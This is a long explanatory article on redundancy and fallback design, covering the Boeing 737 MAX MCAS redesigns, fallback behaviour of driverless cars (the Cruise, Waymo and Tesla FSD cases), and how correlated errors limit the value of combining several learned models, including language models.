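In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) challenged Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted movement of the controls. The false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which loudly vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and such a reading can corrupt the displayed airspeed and altitude. The NTSB wanted Boeing to consider how all these alerts together would affect the pilots' response, and to change the design,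 procedures or training where pilots might not react as assumed.

That was the first of seven recommendations. Others called for the same review of other airliners, better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and cockpit systems that help crews sort out several alerts at once. In 2020 the FAA replied that it had reviewed the 737 MAX's safety analysis on these points. It was still working on plans for other aircraft and new methods.

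Many aircraft lacked an alert that might have helped. Boeing had intended "AOA DISAGREE", which tells pilots that the angle-of-attack vanes differ, to be standard on every 737 MAX. By mistake, the software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The FAA notes that nobody identified this error until the aircraft was in service. Pilots were supposed to be the safeguard against a false vane reading, but those without the gauge had no direct indication that the vanes disagreed.

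### Why Boeing used one sensor

The Seattle Times published a possible explanation in March 2019, which kleinbl00 quotes on the discussion site Hubski. Rick Ludtke, a former Boeing engineer who worked with the designers of MCAS but not on the system itself, thinks a two-sensor design that shut itself off would have needed a cockpit alert to tell pilots it was off. Pilots might then have needed training on the alert and the system behind it, possibly in a simulator. Ludtke considered simulator training "off the table".

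Boeing said its internal analysis had found a single source of data acceptable and in line with industry standards, because pilots could counteract a wrong input. Andrew Kornecki, a former professor who had studied redundancy in Boeing and Airbus aircraft, partly agreed. In The Seattle Times' *Boeing 737 MAX had lack of redundancies* (2019), he accepted one or two sensors if all pilots were trained well enough to handle a failure, but said he would have preferred both the training and a third sensor.

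Other evidence suggests that Boeing wanted to keep training to a minimum. The House Transportation Committee's report on the aircraft describes Level B training, which pilots complete on a computer, as a design objective. In an internal complaint, another engineer, Curtis Ewbank, wrote that an executive had rejected a study of a backup system for measuring airspeed because it could increase costs and pilot training. Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max* adds that Ewbank was not sure the system would have prevented the crashes, and that Boeing declined to confirm the complaint existed. None of this proves that Boeing chose one vane to avoid training.

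The 2020 redesign only partly matches Ludtke's prediction. MCAS now shuts itself off when the vanes disagree, and it uses a warning light that the aircraft already had. Pilots had to complete a simulator session before flying the 737 MAX again, but an expert panel that advised the FAA described this as a one-time requirement, which Boeing had proposed because the aircraft had been out of service for more than a year. The requirement left the normal level of training unchanged. Ludtke's explanation could still be right, because the incentive depended on what Boeing expected when it designed the aircraft.

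### Two sensors that can switch the function off

For the second design, the FAA required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The new software compares both vanes, limits what MCAS can do if a false angle still reaches it, and responds differently to different faults.

| Fault | Response of the 2020 design |
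|---|---|
| The vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | MCAS and Speed Trim switch off for the rest of the flight |
| One vane's circuit fails and the aircraft detects it | MCAS and Speed Trim continue on the other vane |
| Both vanes give similar false high angles | MCAS makes one command of at most 2.5 degrees |
| Repeated commands move the stabiliser to a set limit | MCAS and Speed Trim switch off for the rest of the flight |
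| One flight control computer sends a wrong trim command | The other computer blocks it and takes over |

Speed Trim, the system that contains MCAS, moves the stabiliser when the aircraft's speed changes in manual flight. The 5.5-degree threshold allows for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose.

The comparison takes time to switch MCAS off, and a false angle could do harm in the meantime. To prevent this, the software uses a form of middle-value selection. It picks the middle of the two current angles and its own previous output, which starts at zero. Suppose MCAS has a threshold of 10 degrees, the previous output is 3, one vane correctly reads 3 and the other jumps to 40. The middle value is still 3. If the previous output is below the threshold, the new output can exceed the threshold only when both vanes read above it, so one false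 reading can't start MCAS.

The same method smooths out a reading whose swings are too small to exceed the comparison threshold. If one vane stays at 2 degrees and the other swings between −2 and 6, the output settles at 2.

A steady error below 5.5 degrees can remain undetected. If one vane reads 5 degrees too low, MCAS starts only when the true angle is 5 degrees above the threshold. The pilot then feels the lighter column for longer and gets no warning that the function is partly lost. The FAA tested vanes with offsets of up to 5.5 degrees and found the aircraft safe and compliant.

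MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. It can't act again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold, and using the trim switches no longer resets it. A separate limit restricts how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total from its position when MCAS first activated. At that limit, pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. The FAA does not expect the limit to be needed, given the other changes.

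The cross-computer monitor guards against an extremely remote computer failure that Boeing and the FAA identified while reviewing the redesign. The failure could move the stabiliser, and the pilots would have to react in time. The two flight control computers now check each other's trim commands. If one computer's command differs from the other's calculation for a total of one second, the other computer blocks it. At MCAS's normal speed, the stabiliser moves about 0.3 degrees in that time.

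For this comparison, both computers use the same input data. This reduces false alarms, but as a result the monitor detects faults in the computers, not in the vanes. Boeing had to change the software after a false alarm during flight tests, when a warning light came on because the two computers had received slightly different data.

Boeing also observed four airline crews in a simulator. Each crew faced at least four of seven failure scenarios, including a vane that broke off just after the nose began to lift for take-off. Four crews are enough to reveal a confusing design but far too few to show that errors are rare. Even if they had handled 16 independent scenarios without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in six, at 95 per cent confidence. The redesign therefore had to reduce the demands on pilots.

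### Continuing on one sensor

The FAA states in its order that the new MCAS needs both vanes to activate, which is true as long as the aircraft treats both as valid. If a vane's circuit breaks or shorts, the air data unit stops marking that vane's angle as valid. The comparison and the middle-value selection then no longer operate, and MCAS depends on the other vane alone for the rest of the flight, just as the first design depended on a single vane. The crew may not learn of the failure until a routine check during the descent triggers the warning light.

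This makes sense if the aim is to keep MCAS available, since the other vane is probably still working. But British pilots and Turkey's aviation authority were among those who wanted MCAS to switch off after certain sensor failures, because a second fault could then activate it.

The FAA's first answer is that this second fault is extremely improbable on the same flight. Suppose, for illustration, that each vane has a detectable failure once every 100,000 hours and starts giving undetected false angles equally often. On a two-hour flight, the chance that one vane fails detectably and the other then starts giving undetected false angles is about 4 in 10 billion, or 2 in 10 billion per hour, which is below the limit for catastrophic failures.

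But a flock of birds could damage both vanes, and then the calculation would not apply. The FAA's second answer still holds if both vanes fail, because MCAS makes only one command, and FAA engineers and pilots confirmed that a crew can control the aircraft afterwards with the column, the trim switches or both. This argument is stronger because it relies on limiting the harm from a malfunction rather than on an estimate of how rarely one occurs.

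### What it costs to lose MCAS

The British pilots' association and the families of people who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight were among those who asked for at least three angle-of-attack sources, so that MCAS could keep running after one failed. The FAA refused to require this because the aircraft can continue to fly and land safely without MCAS. It compared losing MCAS to losing an engine. A twin-engine airliner has to meet all the rules with both engines running, but after one fails, it only has to be able to keep flying safely and land.

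This also explains how the 737 MAX can need MCAS for certification but still fly without it. The column-force rules apply to an aircraft in full working order, and FAA rules, including 25.672 on stability augmentation, let a manufacturer meet them with an automatic system. If that system fails, the column feels lighter at high angles of attack, but the pilot can still push it forward and lower the nose. The FAA checked this in flight tests and also found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with MCAS off.

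The earlier exposure formula can be used to estimate how often a pilot might need MCAS and not have it. Suppose disagreement between the vanes disables MCAS once in 10,000 flight hours. On two-hour flights, it then stays off for an average of one hour, because the FAA no longer lets an aircraft depart with Speed Trim inoperative. How often pilots need MCAS is harder to estimate. The FAA's two figures for situations that require a stall warning, 1 in 100 flights and 4 in a million, are a rough guide. They are probably too high, since MCAS works only in manual flight with the flaps up.

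With these assumptions, a pilot would reach a high angle of attack without MCAS between 2 times in 10 billion hours and 5 times in 10 million hours. The higher rate would be acceptable for a failure classed as major, but not for one classed as hazardous. The case for a function that switches itself off therefore depends heavily on the FAA's judgement that pilots can manage a lighter column. The departure rule also supports this design, because it keeps the time without MCAS short.

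The loss of MCAS and the need for it may be related. The false angle-of-attack reading that disables MCAS can also set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed display, and a distracted crew may be more likely to fly at too high an angle of attack. If this happened after one in 1,000 disconnections, MCAS would be unavailable when needed once in 10 million hours, a rate 500 times the lower estimate above. A third angle-of-attack source used only to keep MCAS running would not prevent the false stick shaker warning or the airspeed errors.

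Jacobsen argues for removing MCAS, which would eliminate its malfunctions, because he considers the aircraft safer without it. FAA tests support part of his case, since they showed that the aircraft remains controllable without the system. But the aircraft would still have to meet the column-force rules. The FAA says MCAS can't be removed unless a comparable system replaces it, and Boeing had not proposed one by 2020.

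### Checks that can identify a faulty vane

Boeing's third design, the enhanced angle-of-attack system, addresses the false data itself. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-10 Safety Changes Unveiled As Flight Tests Ramp Up*, EASA made the system a precondition for clearing the 737 MAX to fly again. Boeing was still testing it in 2022, after the aircraft had returned to service, so EASA can't have required a finished system before clearing the aircraft.

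Descriptions of how it works differ. Aviation Week reported in 2022 that a "synthetic" sensor calculates an angle from five aircraft parameters and continuously compares it with the two vanes. That would make it a third source of data, although not a third vane. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) instead describes five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as expected. The company gives three examples:

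- As the aircraft lifts its nose for take-off, the vane should briefly turn to a high angle.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the angle should be close to zero.
- If a bird hits the vane, the angle may jump to a very high value while the electric current that keeps the vane free of ice stops.

When a vane fails one of these checks, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value. The pilots' displays show "AOA FAIL" and indicate whether the left or right vane is at fault.

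US law calls the system a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", and the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) uses the same phrase without explaining the mechanism. That phrase and Boeing's account may describe the same system, since software needs other flight data to determine how a vane should behave. But Boeing's account supports calling the system a set of checks on the existing vanes, and it doesn't mention a third angle of attack value that could be used in a vote.

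Unlike a comparison of two vanes, the monitors check each vane against its expected behaviour, so they can identify which one is wrong and could in principle detect two vanes with the same error. The bird-strike check also uses an electrical measurement that doesn't depend on the angle. However, two vanes that froze during the climb, as on Lufthansa flight 1829, would already have passed the two take-off checks in Boeing's examples, so another monitor would have to detect them.

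Boeing doesn't explain what MCAS does when a monitor rejects one vane. If the flight control computers keep their 2020 logic and receive the rejected angle as invalid, MCAS would continue using the other vane, so a fault that switches off the second design would leave the third one running. But if a monitor rejected the healthy vane by mistake, MCAS would rely on the faulty one, so the limits on its commands would still matter.

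Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records of the 737 NG and 737 MAX for angle-of-attack sensor failures. They say the new monitors would have caught every one. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own result, and the engineers may have designed the monitors with some of those failures in mind. It also doesn't show how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane or how they would handle a new kind of fault. Airbus's filter on the A330 had worked for millions of hours before Qantas flight 72 exposed a gap in it.

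The third design also lets pilots silence a false stick shaker. In 2020, pilots' groups asked the FAA for a procedure to do this by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA declined because it found that a false warning could distract the crew but did not make the aircraft harder to control, and that not all pilots could easily reach the breakers from their seats. Canada's regulator, however, concluded that the constant noise and vibration affected pilots' ability to keep flying safely, and required Boeing to add a switch. According to Aviation Week, turning off the stick shaker also removes the extra column force that the aircraft applies near a stall. If the monitors miss a fault, pilots can use the switch to stop the false warning, but they must first be sure that it is false.

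The certification of the 737-10 triggered two deadlines for the rest of the fleet. AVweb reports that from October 2027, the FAA will certify newly built 737 MAX aircraft as airworthy only if they have the new system and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Aircraft already in service must have both by October 2029. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* notes that Boeing, as holder of the type certificate, must pay for the changes, which include a new cockpit panel as well as software. Until the 2029 deadline, airlines can operate both designs, so the same vane fault may produce "AOA DISAGREE" on one aircraft and "AOA FAIL" on another.

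## Automated vehicles that have no driver to hand back to

MCAS can switch itself off because two pilots remain to fly the aircraft. Similarly, if a sensor fails in a car with adaptive cruise control and lane centring, the system can sound a warning and release the controls, because the driver should already be watching the road. A driverless taxi can't do this, because its passengers may be asleep and some of the newest models have no steering wheel or pedals. After a fault, the taxi must keep perceiving the road, steering and braking until it has stopped somewhere acceptable.

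The SAE J3016 standard distinguishes levels of driving automation partly by who handles the fallback when the system fails. At Level 2 the driver supervises all the time. At Level 3, called conditionally automated driving, the driver takes over on request. At Level 4 the system has to deal with its own failures, at least on the roads and in the conditions its maker designed it for.

### Coming to a stop after a fault

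The standard calls the end of a successful fallback a minimal-risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway meets this definition, as does one parked in a side street. A post at Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society argues that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal-risk condition.

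A better stopping place usually takes longer to reach. A car travelling at 80 km/h can stop in its lane in about six seconds. If the next exit is 3 km away, the car needs more than two minutes to get there, and its remaining equipment has to work throughout. A car that has lost one of two brake units might therefore continue to the exit, while one that has lost its main computer might stop on the shoulder or in its lane.

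In an ordinary car, the driver's muscles are the backup for powered steering and braking. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort, and the brake pedal usually still works without its booster. A driverless car needs powered backups for both, so designers duplicate the parts it needs to stop.

| Part that fails | What takes over | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
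| Main computer | A second computer, often with fewer sensors | The car ends the trip and stops |
| One brake unit | The other brake unit | The stopping distance may increase |
| One steering motor | The other steering motor | The car may have to turn more slowly |
| One power supply | The other power supply | The car may lose one of each pair at once |

Losing a power supply is especially hard to handle because it can disable several parts at once. Suppose the main computer can command only brake unit A, and the second computer only unit B. If one battery feeds the main computer and unit B, its failure leaves the second computer and unit A working, but the second computer cannot command unit A. Each battery should therefore feed a complete chain from sensor to brake.

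While everything works, the main computer can regularly send the second one an updated stopping path. If these messages stop, the second computer steers and brakes along the last path it received. At 100 km/h the car covers 28 metres every second, so the traffic ahead may soon differ from what the main computer predicted. The second computer therefore needs at least enough sensing to brake for an obstacle on the path.

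The second computer has to drive only briefly, but it must be working when the main one fails. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 hours, independently of the other, and a stop takes 20 seconds. If the second computer is always working at the start of the stop, both fail about 6 times in 100 billion hours. If its failures are latent and found only when technicians test it every ten hours, both fail about 5 times in 100 million hours, or 900 times as often. Checking the second computer continuously therefore improves safety far more than shortening the stop by a few seconds.

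### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a fallback even though a driver is present. UNECE hosts the vehicle regulations that many countries apply. Regulation No 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed for long periods while the driver stays available to take over. It took effect in January 2021 and originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres.

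If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before starting a minimal-risk manoeuvre, although it may start immediately after a severe failure. It should then brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds, then needs another nine seconds and 160 metres to stop. The system must therefore be able to keep driving for at least 19 seconds after it requests a takeover.

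On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for vehicles that need no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the framework as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists the UN regulation as number 185, covering passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light vehicles.

The new regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and have a safety management system. This gives them more freedom than a fixed waiting time or braking limit would, but the approval authority has more to judge.

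The treaty behind these regulations gives governments six months after formal notification to reject a new regulation, so Regulation 185 could not take effect before the end of 2026. The United States is not a party to that treaty, and the vehicles in the two San Francisco cases below did not need approval under it.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The robotaxi then began to pull over with the woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She was severely injured but survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

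The car had already come to a stable stop, and it did further harm by moving to what was supposed to be a safer place. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the car. Choosing the right fallback therefore depended on the same perception software that had misinterpreted the collision, and duplicate brakes or steering could not have corrected that mistake.

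Suppose pulling over prevents one serious injury in every 1,000 stops, because other vehicles would otherwise run into the stationary car. Suppose also that moving the car with someone underneath always causes a serious injury. Pulling over then reduces harm only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. After a collision with a pedestrian, an estimate that low is rarely justified unless the software has located the person.

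In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. Another possible safeguard is to keep the car stationary until a person has checked the scene remotely.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses remote staff to check unclear situations. These checks contributed to a traffic jam on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation.

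Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo puts the spike at about 5 p.m. Some cars stood still at junctions while waiting for an answer, and the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Even a small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. Most cars get an answer quickly at eight requests a minute, but at 12 the backlog grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front of the queue. The waiting cars also obstruct traffic, which may create more unclear situations and more requests.

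The delays affected the emergency services. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, reported three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold. At a later hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo apologised and agreed with city officials that first responders too often had to remove disabled vehicles.

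Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". This matches Waymo's account. More equipment on each car would not have changed the fact that the same power cut affected them all, or that they all depended on the same limited group of people.

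An analysis of one car at a time can miss the risk of many cars stopping together. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops unexpectedly once in 1,000 hours and blocks the road for ten minutes. If the stops are independent, the fleet blocks no road about 85 per cent of the time. But a city-wide event can stop many cars in the same streets within minutes. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco blocked others, so an operator might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

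A fault in the fleet itself can have the same effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction". Police reported no injuries, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

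After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the remote staff's workload, but if they make fewer checks, more will depend on the cars' own decisions. The 7,000 crossings suggest that these decisions are usually good, although the total doesn't separate crossings that staff confirmed from those they did not.

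### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

A car can start a fallback in time only if it detects the danger, and companies disagree about which sensors this requires. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise.

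Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called sensor-based systems "doomed" in comparison, according to a copy of a report by The Verge (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2024). *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site, attributes to him the more specific argument that conflicting data from several sensors create an ambiguity that is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. It adds that Tesla tried its own high-resolution radar on some cars but concluded that radar made the useful signal harder to separate from noise.

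Musk describes a real problem. A radar may return a strong echo from a metal sign above the road while the cameras show a clear lane. The car may be hit from behind if it brakes for every such echo, or run into a stationary lorry if it ignores them all. As with the two sensors on an accelerator pedal, disagreement alone doesn't show which source is wrong. Using only one kind of sensor also makes the car cheaper and its software simpler.

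But the car can often estimate which sensor is more reliable in the current conditions. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead in one of every 1,000 moments. The radar misses 10 per cent of obstacles, and the camera misses 0.1 per cent in clear weather and 50 per cent in glare. Each gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of moments without an obstacle. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not, and their errors are independent, the chance of an obstacle is about 1 in 11,000 in clear weather and 1 in 23 in glare. The car can reasonably ignore the radar in clear weather, but it should slow down in glare.

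Removing the radar would end the disagreement but leave the uncertainty, because the camera in this example would still miss half of all obstacles in glare. The first version of MCAS also had no sensor disagreements to resolve, because it used only one angle-of-attack vane.

The main argument for mixing sensors is design diversity. Fog may obscure the road from every camera on a car, but it affects radar much less, and glare does not affect radar at all. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, although dense fog scatters its pulses. The software that combines the sensor data can still contain errors, as the A330's filter did, so a car with more kinds of sensor is not automatically safer.

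Relying on cameras alone is easier to defend when a supervising driver can take over. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* reports that Tesla began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. In such a car, a warning that camera visibility is too poor has to trigger a safe stop instead of a driver takeover.

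### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether FSD detects when its camera images are no longer clear enough. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. When it closed that stage in March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

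According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its vision, such as glare and dust or other airborne obscurants, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

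When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it introduced a degradation detection system that is supposed to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. But glare is not a camera fault, so the software must recognise from the images themselves that they no longer show the road reliably.

The timing of the warning matters as much as detection. Suppose fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over, and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 100 km/h, the car would travel about 125 metres before stopping, so a warning given when an obstacle becomes visible would come too late. The system has to respond to the fog itself, by slowing to below about 60 km/h or by warning the driver well before an obstacle appears.

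Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla found in its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it says eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

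In July, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility, its detection, the alert and the disengagement. It also asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking had led to more missed detections, and why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Fewer or gentler alerts annoy drivers less, but they may make a real problem easier to overlook.

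NHTSA also requested all material related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded or whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Tesla maintains that FSD requires a "fully attentive" driver, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. An attentive driver may notice fog or glare without an alert. But NHTSA suggests in its letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to intervene. The agency also questions Tesla's advertising, including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

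The investigation is now an engineering analysis, a later stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that it covers 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as open in October, so the defect remains an allegation.

### What crash data can settle

The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD's warnings can fail in ordinary glare and dust. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how far cars have driven with FSD in such conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility. There may also have been more than nine crashes, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

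Crash reports may also not show whether the driver or the system was in control. UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* explains that US carmakers must report a fatal crash if driver assistance was active within 30 seconds before the impact. Tesla confirmed that it was active within that period before the New Jersey crash in August 2026, but the driver could have taken over before the car left the road. Tesla withheld its description of the crash and the software version as confidential.

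Regulators depend on companies to point out what matters in the data. After the San Francisco collision, Cruise published the findings of a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The review found that Cruise had shown regulators, or tried to show them, a video in which the dragging was visible, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. It did not find evidence establishing that Cruise intended to deceive them.

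Comparing Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates wouldn't settle the sensor dispute, because the two fleets also differ in their software, the roads they use and whether a driver supervises. Engineers could better isolate the sensors' effect by replaying the same recorded drives with and without the radar or lidar data and comparing how early the software detects each hazard.

Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. Waymo cited more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving in December 2025. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million vehicle miles, so a fleet no safer than average would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. Less serious crashes are more common and allow an earlier comparison, but human drivers don't report all of theirs.

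Crash statistics also leave out most of the harm that a stationary car can do. For example, a robotaxi can delay a fire engine at a dark junction without touching another vehicle. California's Public Utilities Commission therefore measures such cases separately, as "stoppage events".

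## Whether several learned models make a redundant system

A driverless car can have two computers, two brake units and two batteries and still hit a lorry that its software doesn't recognise. That software is usually a learned function, most often a neural network. Engineers train it on labelled images rather than writing rules for what a lorry looks like. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match most of the labels.

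A function that uses a learned model can fail because the computer running it breaks, or because the model gives a wrong output for a particular image even though the computer and model are both intact. A second computer running a copy of the model protects against hardware failure. Identical models give practically identical outputs for the same input, so comparing their outputs with a very tight threshold can catch almost any hardware fault that alters the result.

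A copy of a learned model repeats all of its errors, much as Ariane 5's backup guidance computer shut down for the same reason as the main one. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), which proposes combining AI models by vote, therefore suggests training models with different architectures or on different data. Such variety helps only to the extent that the models make errors on different inputs.

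### How often two models are wrong together

Suppose two models each give a wrong output for 1 per cent of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for 0.01 per cent, or 100 inputs in a million. If the second model errs in 30 per cent of the cases where the first does, both are wrong for 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 in a million. That is fewer than the 10,000 errors of a single model, but 30 times as many as if the errors were independent.

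| Second model | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| Errs in 30% of the first one's errors | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Identical copy | 0% | 1% |

Comparing the models' outputs can catch the errors in the middle column, although the system may then have to slow down or stop. As with redundant hardware, the comparison misses joint errors only when the wrong outputs match, such as when both models label a cyclist as a motorcycle. If 60 per cent of the joint errors in the example match, the comparison misses errors on 0.18 per cent of all inputs.

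When a question has only one wrong answer, two models that are both wrong give the same output. For example, both may report a clear lane when a pedestrian is on the road. Comparing their outputs therefore cannot reveal any obstacle that both models miss.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two models with the same small error rate *p*:

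chance that both are wrong ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. In the 30 per cent example, *ρ* is about 0.29. If better training cut each model's error rate to 1 in 10,000 and the correlation stayed the same, both would be wrong about 3 times in 100,000, compared with once in 100 million if their errors were independent. The correlation matters more as the individual models improve, as the beta factor does for hardware channels.

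### Why separately trained models err on the same inputs

Two companies may train their models on the same public dataset, in which overturned lorries rarely appear. If they use separate datasets, both may still have collected their images mainly in good weather. Some inputs are also hard for any model. A distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels, and one behind a parked van may not be visible at all.

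Models can also rely on the same features, the patterns in the data that determine their outputs. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) compared pairs of image classifiers. Pairs that shared many features consistently made many of the same mistakes, while the number of shared mistakes varied widely among pairs that shared few features.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested which differences between two networks reduce the correlation. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs of animals and machines. In some pairs the two networks had different architectures, in some they had different random starting weights, and in some they learned from separate halves of the training data. The last two columns below follow from the measured correlations and accuracies.

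| Task | Correlation, same data | Correlation, separate data | Both wrong, same data | Both wrong, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.57–0.58 | about 6.5% | about 6.4% |
| Photographs | 0.73–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 | about 23% | about 26% |

Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation but also made them less accurate, so both were wrong at the same time about as often as before on the letters and more often on the photographs. A low correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a pair is safer.

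The models' errors were most strongly correlated where the models were most confident. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the letters by how certain the two outputs were, the error correlation was 1.0 in the most certain eighth, even for networks with separate training data, and about 0.25 in the least certain eighth. The most certain group probably contained few errors, and some of those may have been wrong labels in the dataset. Still, a system that relies on two models because both are confident would accept these errors.

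The researchers also tried to make the networks err differently by penalising shared mistakes during training. A strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy on the letters fell from 91 to 72 per cent. A milder penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point from about 93.5 per cent, far less than independence would give.

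These networks were small and their tasks easy, but larger networks show a similar pattern. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) examined sixteen standard image classifiers and found that different networks made more similar errors than different people did. A second network may therefore add less diversity than a second human observer would.

### Language models and the same wrong answer

The largest comparisons of errors between models concern language models, which generate text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly.

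| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Restricting the count in this way avoids the common mistake of treating high overall agreement as strong evidence of shared errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions because both are usually right.

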